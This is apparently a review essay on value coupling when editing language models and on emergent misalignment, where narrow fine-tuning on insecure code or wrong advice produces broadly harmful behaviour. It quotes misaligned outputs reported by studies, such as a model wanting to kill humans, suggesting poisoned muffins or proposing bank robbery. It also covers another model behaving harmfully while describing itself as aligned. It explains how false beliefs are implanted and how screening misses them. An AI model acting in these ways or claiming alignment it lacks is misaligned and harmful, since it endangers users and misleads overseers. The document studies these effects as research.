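The experiments were meant to strengthen security and weaken power, stimulation and hedonism. In the prompting condition, four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B) were given two, four or eight examples of decisions that favoured or rejected the target value. Prompting is a useful comparison, though it isn't a post-hoc edit because it leaves the weights unchanged.

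With eight examples, Gemini's gain on hedonism was 0.83 and GPT-4o-mini's was 0.06, yet both had a coupling score (nVAT) of 0.13. Chen and Shen emphasise that similar gains can come with different amounts of coupling, but the scores vary little compared with their standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.02. The more striking result is that coupling hardly depends on how far the target moved, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a tax on each unit of change.

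They also trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B, using either supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The table shows averages over the saved versions of each model. A positive gain means the target moved as intended.

| Target | Gain, fine-tuning | Gain, DPO | nVAT, fine-tuning | nVAT, DPO |
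|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Weaken hedonism | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Weaken power | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Strengthen security | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Weaken stimulation | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Chen and Shen conclude that fine-tuning achieves higher gains with modest coupling, while DPO's gains come with more coupling. This fits their results for stimulation, where fine-tuning's gain was three times as large as DPO's at the same nVAT. It doesn't fit power, the case they plot in detail, where fine-tuning barely changed the target, so its low coupling isn't an advantage. Both methods moved security in the wrong direction.

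Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle, were often among the most strongly coupled values. Chen and Shen take this as a sign that models share the human structure of values. However, many of the strongest links joined values from distant parts of the circle. The paper's results tables also give gains and coupling scores rather than the average shift in each untargeted value, so they don't show whether conformity rises when security does.

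### Ten adapters for five traits

The evidence on personality traits is clearer. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained ten LoRA adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five traits. They worked with six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion weights. Their character-training pipeline used a short constitution with instructions for the model to be high or low on one trait and not to vary on the other four.

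All ten adapters changed their target trait, both in the model's answers to a multiple-choice personality questionnaire and in a judge model's scores of its writing. Each adapter changed its target trait more than any other trait, but other traits also changed, despite the instruction to keep them constant.

An adapter produces a change in the weights, ΔW, that developers can scale and add to other changes:

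W' = W + a₁ΔW₁ + a₂ΔW₂

Setting the first adapter's scale, a₁, to 0.5 gives a milder version of its trait, and setting it to −1 reverses the adapter, so that one trained to raise neuroticism lowers it. The target trait changed mostly steadily with the scale. When Llama-3.1-8B had one adapter that lowers conscientiousness and another that raises extraversion, each trait ended up close to the level its own adapter had produced alone. The combined effect on the other three traits was harder to predict. In tests with five adapters at once, one per trait, general knowledge was likely to suffer once the scales added up to more than about 2, although larger models degraded less.

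The adapters also changed behaviour that personality questionnaires don't measure. Lowering agreeableness made Llama comply with more harmful requests, even though agreeable people are expected to be more compliant. The constitution's definition of agreeableness includes altruism as well as compliance, and the loss of altruism may have mattered more.

Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter with the same pipeline and a constitution that specified no change in any trait. The control still changed the model, most clearly in how often it apologised when a user disputed a correct answer. It shifted this rate almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did, so most of the agreeableness adapter's effect on apologies may come from the training procedure rather than the trait.

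Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. To look for traits specific to language models, they had Llama answer 72 questions about its behaviour after each of 2,500 simulated conversations. They found four groups of answers that varied together: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it, and both reduced epistemic caution. If initiative and caution were simply opposed, the two adapters should have moved caution in opposite directions, so something else in the training probably contributed to the drop.

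### What values share inside the network

Different values could move together because they depend on the same parts of the model. In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate simple classifier on each attention head's activations to detect whether a response is honest, harmless or helpful, or has one of three qualities of style. For each of honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, fewer than 3% of the heads in Qwen3-8B yielded a classifier with better than 80% accuracy.

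To test whether the heads affect behaviour, the team nearly silenced the top 15% for each value. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of honest answers fell from 61% to 14%, while silencing the same number of random heads reduced it to 41%. Silencing the heads for honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness also damaged the other two values, because the three sets of heads overlap considerably.

Two values can share an attention head and still be adjusted separately. In most of the heads that honesty and harmlessness share, their directions are nearly at right angles, so pushing along one doesn't automatically push along the other. The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness are somewhat similar. When the team strengthened all six qualities in Qwen3-8B at once, honesty rose from 74% to 82% on one dataset and harmlessness fell from 70% to 66%. The drop in harmlessness is eight answers out of 200, so it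 is weak evidence of a real trade-off.

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, tried to map which values influence which. They had two small models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, answer a value questionnaire in 100 different roles and in no role, while strengthening one of 25 internal features at a time. They then used a standard causal discovery algorithm to turn the 2,525 resulting sets of scores into a graph of arrows between 17 values. If an arrow leads from empathy to understanding, a change in empathy should change understanding. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph based on Schwartz's theory.

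In tests with new roles and questions, the values that the learned graph predicted would change did so 57% to 74% of the time, compared with 43% to 51% for GPT-4o's graph. But values that the learned graph predicted would stay the same also changed 46% to 56% of the time, so it is a modest guide to side effects. GPT-4o's graph was misleading, since in every condition the values it predicted would stay the same changed more often than those it predicted would change. This result gives little support for a human-like value structure, although the questionnaire included items such as social cynicism and anxiety disorder that are not among Schwartz's ten values.

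Some models confuse unrelated kinds of goodness. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked models to rate the grammar of sentences about good and bad deeds. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5-7B gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages and −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop. Across 68 sentences, the model's grammar and morality ratings had a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.05 for human raters.

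Morality also influenced price ratings. The researchers put a watch or a clock in the background of each deed and asked models to rate economic value. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings followed the morality of the deed (0.73) far more closely than the price of the object (0.30 at most). But neither bad grammar nor an expensive watch affected the moral ratings. Large closed models kept the categories separate, but morality affected the price ratings of some smaller ones, including GPT-5.4 nano.

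When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of Qwen's activations, the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Representations of morality and price were similarly entangled in models without any post-training, so the entanglement seems to begin in pretraining, perhaps because people use the word "good" in many senses. Cho and colleagues suggest that harmful behaviour may likewise spread after narrow fine-tuning because the network already represents different kinds of badness close together, but they have not yet tested this.

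### When values should move together

Chen and Shen count any unintended joint movement as a tax, whether its results are good or bad. This is a reasonable measure of the developer's control but too strict a measure of character, because a consistent character cannot change one value and leave everything else alone. Bardi and Goodwin's *Dual Route to value change* lists maintaining consistency as one of five things that help to change people's values. If an edit made a model put candour above comfort but left its opinion of white lies unchanged, the edit would score well on selectivity but leave two values in conflict.

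A low coupling score can be a bad sign. Suppose security and stimulation conflict in some scenes but not in others. A model trained to value security should turn against thrill-seeking mainly in the scenes where it is dangerous, which would produce a strong negative correlation between the changes in the two values. If the changes were independent, that would suggest the model is not weighing the two values against each other.

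One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the new value gives the character a reason for the other change. For example, a character that wants to be candid has a reason to stop flattering people. The entanglement that Cho and colleagues found is a fault on any view, because someone's decision to donate a kidney is no reason to raise the estimated value of a nurse's watch. The extra or missing apology that comes from the training procedure is also a fault, because no trait explains it.

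Other cases are less clear. In an example from Chen and Shen, volunteers are helping families at a crowded health fair. The model first wrote that it would guide families to the right services and watch their children. After a prompt that discouraged power, it wrote that it would stand back and let the families manage on their own. Power is opposed to benevolence on Schwartz's circle, so a model that cares less about power should be at least as willing to help. The model seems to have treated guiding people as a way of exercising authority over them. A person could think like this too. If the model does so everywhere, its character is consistent, but it isn't the one the developer wanted.

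The circle of human values alone isn't enough to predict how training one value in a model will move the others. Some human values are linked because acting on one rules out acting on another. These links apply to a model too, since it can't recommend both a safe investment and a reckless one for the same money. Other links may come from people's upbringing or circumstances, and a model could lack them without contradicting itself.

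Training one trait can change other behavior in ways that make sense but are unwelcome. In tests by Baines and colleagues, raising agreeableness made Llama refuse more harmful requests, as one would expect of a more altruistic character, but also more harmless ones. Adding the adapter for high conscientiousness kept most of the added refusals of harmful requests and removed most of the unnecessary ones.

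## Why fine-tuning on a narrow task can change the whole character

The Big Five adapters were trained on text meant to display a trait. Fine-tuning can also change a model's character unintentionally, even when the examples contain only computer code.

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident in early 2025 while studying what language models know about themselves. They assembled 6,000 programming requests, such as one for a function that copies a file, and paired each with code that contained a security flaw. The examples did not mention the flaws. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on this data. The model wrote that it would like to kill humans who were dangerous to it when they asked about its wishes, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze when they wrote that they had had enough of their husband (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something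 Evil*, 2025). The team used the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful examples.

### How often it happens, and the controls

*Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions the rate was 5.9%, so the new behaviour extends beyond coding but is absent from most answers.

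The model trained on insecure code still refused some harmful requests, such as one for a napalm recipe. Betley's team also tested models fine-tuned to comply with dangerous requests, and these gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than it did.

The size of the effect depends on the model and the question. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed it at lower rates, and GPT-4o mini showed it only when the researchers asked for code. Carlos Carrasco-Farré notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026) that some newer models reached rates of about 50%. He adds that harmful answers are more common when the prompt is formatted like the training data, for example as a code template.

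Researchers check whether security flaws in the training code cause the change by training a control model on secure code. Costa and Vicente (2026) did this for four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They had GPT-4o score the answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
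|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on secure code did not lower the two GPT models' scores, so the flaws in the insecure code account for their whole decline. But it lowered Qwen3's score by 11 points, about a third of the drop after insecure code. Some of what looks like a new character in Qwen3 therefore probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

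Betley and colleagues also ran a control that kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it as material for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared, although later experiments have complicated this result. The model learns to write nearly the same code in both cases, so the code alone can't explain the difference.

### Training examples as evidence about the Assistant

The persona selection model offers an explanation. For each training example, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give that answer. A competent and honest assistant would be unlikely to insert a vulnerability into a customer's program without telling them. Someone malicious, or someone who treats the request as a joke, would be more likely to do it. On this account, training on such examples shifts the Assistant towards characters like these, who also behave differently on unrelated subjects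 such as marriage or money.

The update rule given earlier shows how quickly this could happen. For two candidate characters, one malicious and one honest, it becomes

odds after n examples = odds before × (p_m / p_h)ⁿ

Here p_m is the probability that the malicious character would write the code in an example, and p_h is the probability that the honest one would. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a malicious Assistant start at one to a billion, and that it is twice as likely as an honest one to write each flawed reply. After thirty examples the odds are about even, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. After 6,000, the probability that the Assistant is honest is almost zero. If the user asks for insecure code for a course, both characters would supply it, so p_m/p_h is close to 1 and the odds hardly change, however many examples follow.

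The account also covers harmless cases. Training a model to use archaic names for birds can lead it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

But GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to the selected questions about 80% of the time, so training doesn't follow this arithmetic literally, unless the malicious character mostly behaves well. It is also hard to predict from this account which character training will favor. An incompetent programmer who means no harm would also write insecure code. Training may favor the malicious character because the code is otherwise competent, which makes its flaws look deliberate. The resulting character may also be inconsistent, since Weckauff and colleagues found that some of these models act harmfully while describing themselves as aligned.

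### The toxic persona feature

If fine-tuning selects a character the model has already learned, its activations should contain some trace of that character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a trace in GPT-4o.

Researchers at OpenAI showed that narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment in fields other than code. For each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields produced broad misalignment, but training on correct answers did not. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money. It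 first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model. During training, the model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for worse advice. A score carries much less information than a written example, which suggests that the training strengthened something already present in the model. In its reasoning, the model sometimes called itself a "bad boy" or another disreputable character instead of ChatGPT.

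To find what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few recognisable parts:

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a direction, called a feature, from a learned dictionary, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most fᵢ are zero for any given token. The autoencoder learned the dictionary's 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's pretraining data. The researchers measured every feature's activation on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and took the thousand features that had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

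The strongest of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable people, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced harmful answers, almost completely in the model trained on insecure code but less so in the one trained on bad legal advice. The improvement after subtraction indicates that fine-tuning had relied on this direction. The addition result is less informative, because any model might act like a villain if researchers push it that way.

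The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Visible misalignment required up to 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. A model's internal representation of the Assistant can apparently start to change before its behavior does.

However, the results point to several characters rather than one villain. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm. Training on obviously wrong advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction and led to more absurd, satirical answers than training on subtly wrong advice did. Each training set also produced its own mixture of harmful behaviours, and none of these mixtures matched the effect of a single feature. This fits the idea that training raises the weight of every character who would have given the bad answers, but "the evil persona" is a misleading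 name for the outcome.

### Removing a persona during training

Wang and colleagues found their features by looking at models that were already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026) instead identified the relevant directions before any harmful training. The study ran the same answer through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer's wording was identical, the difference in activations mainly reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

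For each of four subject areas, the four main directions of this difference form a subspace. These subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. About 82% of the shared part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style. So the network seems to have a representation of a reckless speaker that does not depend on the topic.

The main experiment removed this subspace from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning:

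h' = h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, and UUᵀh is the part of the activation h that lies within it. The intervention reduced the share of misaligned answers to broad test questions from 27.7% to 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised misalignment from 0% to as much as 45.4%, with larger additions causing more misalignment. Adding a random vector had no effect.

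These results are stronger evidence for the persona account than a correlation would be, because the directions were fixed in advance and controlled behaviour both ways. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to 0.00. The researcher therefore couldn't tell whether the projection had removed only misalignment or the ability to play any bad character. The two scores also come from the same alignment scale, so the loss of the narrow task isn't an independent finding.

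The same projection had almost no effect when the study applied it to the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to update each weight. Misalignment was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. The projection blocks weight changes that would write directly into the persona subspace, but other changes can evidently produce the same activations. The comparison isn't exact, because the gradient experiments trained fewer of the model's matrices. Still, it suggests that finding a direction that expresses a character doesn't necessarily let developers edit that character out of the weights. Removing the subspace from the activations of an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of its misalignment.

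The study also compared the persona account with one in which broad misalignment is just a by-product, because training changes whatever weights help with the narrow task and some of them happen to affect other behaviour. The evidence supports a mixture of the two. The first training step on insecure code moved the model further towards misaligned answers than the same code with an educational framing did, as the persona account predicts. However, the difference was only about 7% of the movement they shared. A first step on harmless chat pointed slightly more towards misalignment than one on insecure code, while a random direction hardly pointed that way at all. After 375 steps, the model's answers did not show the expected difference between the two framings. These results come from one model of modest size.

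### Looking for the source in web text

If the misaligned characters come from pretraining, researchers should be able to find the kind of text that taught them to the model. In August 2026, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and on good answers in the same fields. The harmful answers produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the good answers produced almost no misalignment.

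Comparing the two versions of each model with sparse autoencoders gave results much like those for GPT-4o. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal and for the assistant's own identity. About a fifth of the features the team picked out as promising could cause misalignment when used for steering, while randomly chosen features almost never did. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, raised misalignment to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning.

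The researchers then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. Mocking prose on all sorts of subjects activated the features related to sarcasm. The companies haven't released their training data, so the documents came from an open collection. They therefore show what kind of text activates a feature, but not which text created it.

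The most surprising result came from fine-tuning models on these documents. The team had a language model write a fitting user request for each document and clean up the formatting, but kept the human author's content and tone. Misalignment never exceeded 4.6%, and at that level about a third of the answers were incoherent. Yet when a model wrote new question-and-answer pairs merely inspired by the same documents, training on them raised misalignment to 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with few incoherent answers. Pairs based on random documents raised it to only 4.0%, so the villainous content mattered as well as the format. Wang and colleagues found something similar with human-written data, which made GPT-4o broadly misaligned only if the model also became slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned at the start.

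Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant rather than teaching a new one. On this view, a villain's blog post is weak evidence about the Assistant, even in the Assistant's turn, because it still reads like a pasted-in web page. A sly reply to a user's question is much stronger evidence. This interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from that of machine-written prose. Testing human-written replies to real questions would help distinguish the two.

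### Why the broad solution may be easier

None of this explains why training doesn't teach the model only to write insecure code. According to Costa and Vicente's summary, Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training reaches broad misalignment more easily than a failure confined to one task.

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could reduce its training error by learning to give bad advice only about medicine, or by learning to give bad advice on any subject. If all the training questions are medical, both behaviours fit the data equally well, and no example penalises the model for giving bad advice about finance or marriage. The broad behaviour is also easier to learn, because the model does not have to recognise medical questions and limit the change to them. It would be easier still if the model already had a direction that represents recklessness in every field, because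 training would only have to strengthen that direction.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule of one fine-tuning run to look for narrower solutions. They found no strong runs that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. This is consistent with the argument, but varying the schedule explores only a small part of what training could do.

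Ease of learning helps to explain why the change is broad, but it explains little about what the change consists of. A model trained on bad car advice could become wrong or careless about everything, and either would be a broad solution. Explaining why the model proposes robbing a bank requires something like a persona. The persona account doesn't explain why training fails to produce a good Assistant with one odd habit, so the two ideas work better together.

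### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that harmful behaviour spreads from the training data to similar prompts and fades as the similarity decreases. They reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona.

To measure similarity, they recorded the activations of the original model on the training prompts and averaged them to get a central point, μ. The distance of a new prompt with activation h is

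distance = 1 − cos(h, μ)

Researchers fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations, and had a judge score the answers to 822 user prompts for harmfulness. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. These figures use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts at the best-performing layer, so distance would predict individual answers less well.

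For comparison, the researchers told four of the original models to be evil, or showed them eight examples of evil answers. If fine-tuning produces a general evil persona, all three methods should give similar patterns, but on average they did not. The average correlation was −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code, −0.08 with the evil prompt and +0.43 with the examples. However, results varied widely between models. In Olmo, the evil prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, close to the −0.65 from fine-tuning, while in Gemma the prompt gave +0.69.

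This is good evidence against a complete switch of character that affects every question equally. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, in which the text of each conversation can influence which character appears. A prompt that resembles the training data may bring out the harmful character more often. An explicit instruction to be evil is also present in every conversation, so there is little reason for its effect to fade as prompts become less like the training data.

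Two other findings by Li and colleagues are harder to explain with a simple persona account. First, rewriting the same training content from advice into code, or from code into advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, whereas a simple persona account predicts that a bad adviser would be just as bad in either format. Second, training on bad medical advice and bad financial advice moved Olmo in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.77), but the directions for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When they removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

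The apparent conflict with the shared persona subspace may arise because the studies measured different things. The subspace study included code when it extracted the reckless speaker from the original model, but the three fine-tuned models it found moving in the same direction had all learned from bad advice, in medicine, finance and sport. Fine-tuning on bad advice in different fields may bring out the same character, while fine-tuning on code may bring out a partly different one.

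Minor properties of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once and protect it from further bad training. The apparent protection depended largely on the length of the responses. When the researchers equalised the lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

### Where the explanations fall short

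The distance between a new question and the training prompts can indicate where a change is likely to appear, but the nature of the change depends on the training answers and what they imply about whoever wrote them. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the secure and insecure code answered the same programming requests, which means any new question was equally far from both sets of training prompts. Only the insecure code made the model malicious, so distance cannot explain why the change was harmful.

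The comparison with a villain also has limits. Costa and Vicente gave a questionnaire about moral values to the original models playing openly toxic characters, and to models trained on insecure code answering as themselves. The original models gave low ratings to care and fairness when playing these characters. Most of the models trained on insecure code rated both highly, along with nearly everything else.

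Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse. When GPT-4o played a hundred different people, it chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. Its answers became cruder for every character, not only for the Assistant. The secure-code result shows that ordinary fine-tuning causes some of this damage. The corresponding change inside Qwen3 was small and mostly confined to the final layers. If they are right, looking for the single character that best matches a misaligned model may be a mistake, because the model's ability to keep characters distinct has also changed.

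*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still describes the cause of the broad effect as contested, partly because researchers have tested their explanations on different training setups. Some of the behaviour fits none of these explanations well. Li and colleagues found that adding random tokens to the end of a question could change the harmfulness of the answers by more than 50 points out of 100. Random tokens carry no information about who the Assistant is, and distance from the training data did not predict the change. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own harmful answers partly predicted it, so the variation isn't pure noise, but nobody has explained what that direction represents.

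## When new behaviour contradicts what the model still believes

Training on insecure code or bad medical advice might suggest a malicious Assistant, because both can hurt someone. Training on enough wrong answers to school arithmetic problems can also cause emergent misalignment, even though those answers hurt nobody. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens when the model learns to state something it still represents as false.

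The persona selection model gives a reason to expect this. A liar and an honest but mistaken person can give the same wrong answer. The answer fits an honest Assistant if the network represents it as true, but a liar becomes the better explanation if the network represents it as false.

### Two measures of belief

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues could not judge belief from the model's ordinary answers, because those are what the training changes. They used two other measures.

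One is a multiple-choice question with six options: the true answer and five wrong ones, ranging from slightly wrong to absurd. The researchers record the probability the model gives to each letter. They rotate the options through all positions so a bias towards the letter A does not affect the result.

The other is a truthfulness probe, trained on the model's activations for statements known to be true or false. It scores a new statement higher if the model's activations for it resemble those for the true statements.

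### Five levels of wrongness

The team used arithmetic word problems and questions about trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They told the model to answer each question incorrectly, then had it rewrite its answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. When a trivia question asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mildly wrong answer placed the tower in Madrid, and one at the highest level said it was floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

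The researchers then deleted the instructions, leaving only questions and answers, and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. In mathematics, misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the highest. In all four domains, models became more misaligned when trained on the kinds of answer that the original model was less likely to give. The correlations were above 0.8 on the questions Betley's team had used and above 0.7 on a set from the UK AI Security Institute. The models kept most of their general knowledge, so the training had not just damaged them generally. On neutral questions, their activations had moved towards dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism.

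These results don't separate the effect of disbelief from that of absurdity, because the answers the model found least believable were also the most absurd. Someone who puts the Eiffel Tower in the sea sounds like a different character from someone who confuses two capitals. There is also some evidence against an explanation based on disbelief, which predicts that obvious errors would misalign a model more than subtle ones. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice, subtle errors misaligned it slightly more. But their advice was harmful as well as false, and a subtle error in harmful advice may look more like deliberate deceit.

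After fine-tuning, the measures of belief disagreed. The models gave answers to open questions that were about as wrong as those in their training data, yet they still favoured the true answers in multiple-choice questions. But the more wrong the training answers were, the less well the probe distinguished answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement internal inconsistency and suggest that it causes the misalignment. Judged by the probe alone, though, the most misaligned models came closest to treating the answers they were trained on as true.

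### Changing one fact

The second experiment is closer to an ordinary update, in which a developer changes a single fact. The team chose twelve facts that the original model clearly represented as true, on subjects such as Brexit, German cannabis law, Pluto and the largest ocean. They used two methods to teach Qwen3.6-27B a false version of each.

For Brexit, the false claim was that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. In the instructed version, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the model to answer questions on the subject incorrectly, using this claim, and never to acknowledge that it was false. In the immersive version, they described a world in which Remain had won, including the consequences, and told the model that it knew this to be true. Under each prompt, the model answered a varied set of questions, including a request from a Londoner to plan a long weekend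 in Paris. The researchers again removed the prompts before fine-tuning, so the training data contained only the answers written under one prompt or the other.

They used the probe to measure how much of the original belief survived:

surviving belief = (T − F) / s

T is the average score of true statements about the fact, F is the average score of the false ones, and s is the standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts. In a made-up example where T is 2.0, F is 0.5 and s is 0.5, the surviving belief is 3. A negative result means the false statements now score higher on average than the true ones.

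All the models trained on instructed answers asserted their false fact when asked, but they differed in how much of the old belief they kept. Those that kept more of it were more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the Institute's. The 0.96 excludes Pluto, which produced more misalignment than the surviving belief predicted. With so few facts, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.9.

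The immersive version caused less misalignment for all twelve facts on Betley's questions and for eleven on the Institute's, where the two versions tied on a fact about mitochondria. Most models trained on the immersive version had a negative surviving belief, so by the probe's measure the false fact had replaced the true one. But the immersive version also caused less misalignment at the same level of surviving belief, so belief as the probe measures it can't account for the whole difference.

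The correlation across facts doesn't establish a cause either. Surviving belief and misalignment both result from the same training, and a third factor could raise both. For example, a basic textbook fact may be hard to overwrite, and denying it may also make the speaker sound like a liar or a crank. The gap between the two versions was widest for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost vanished for some facts from the news.

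Comparing two versions of the same fact is better evidence because the claim stays constant, although the wording still differs. The model that wrote the instructed answers was playing someone who gives wrong answers on purpose, while the one that wrote the immersive answers was playing someone sincere. Traces of those roles may remain in the text, and the fine-tuned model could learn them whether or not it accepts the fact.

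### Why screening the data did not help

The team used seven of the facts to test several ways of spotting the more dangerous dataset in advance. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25% of the answers in any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25%. The same judge could recognise harmful answers, since it flagged more than 95% of those in datasets of bad medical and financial advice.

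A classifier based on word counts distinguished instructed answers from immersive ones with 89% accuracy. On a fact it had not been trained on, its accuracy fell to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It had mostly learned wording specific to each fact, so it would not help a developer screen new data.

Persona vectors detected that the data was false. Both versions scored higher than matching true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but by similar amounts. In fact-by-fact comparisons, only the sycophancy vector separated the two versions every time. This may be because of the instruction to assert the claim without qualification, in which case the vector would not separate versions made in another way. A developer would therefore do better to test the model after an update than to rely on filtering the data. Checking that the model states the new fact isn't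 enough, because the most misaligned models did that too.

### How deeply training can implant a belief

If the conflict causes the damage, a developer could try to make the model fully accept the new fact. A common method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on large numbers of generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that take the fact for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 such documents per fact mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

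They measured belief depth in three ways: whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for real knowledge. One model learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A deep belief should affect the code it writes for a smart oven and its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also survive four turns of debate with another model.

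For most facts, document training passed these tests, and giving the model longer to reason hardly weakened the beliefs it implanted. A persuasive system prompt also led the model to use the false fact in related tasks, but the model often dropped it when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that rewrites specific associations in the weights, did poorly throughout.

Trained beliefs that contradict basic knowledge remained fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text. A developer who tested the model only on physics problems would miss this inconsistency.

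The experiments also show a weakness in truthfulness probes. The standard probe classed many of the prompted falsehoods as true, although the model abandoned them under pressure. So even if a probe finds little remaining belief in the truth, the new belief may not be deep. A stricter probe, trained to find implanted falsehoods, detected most of them, including those from document training, but missed the most plausible ones. Even that probe may respond to oddities of generated text, such as words expressing surprise, instead of disbelief.

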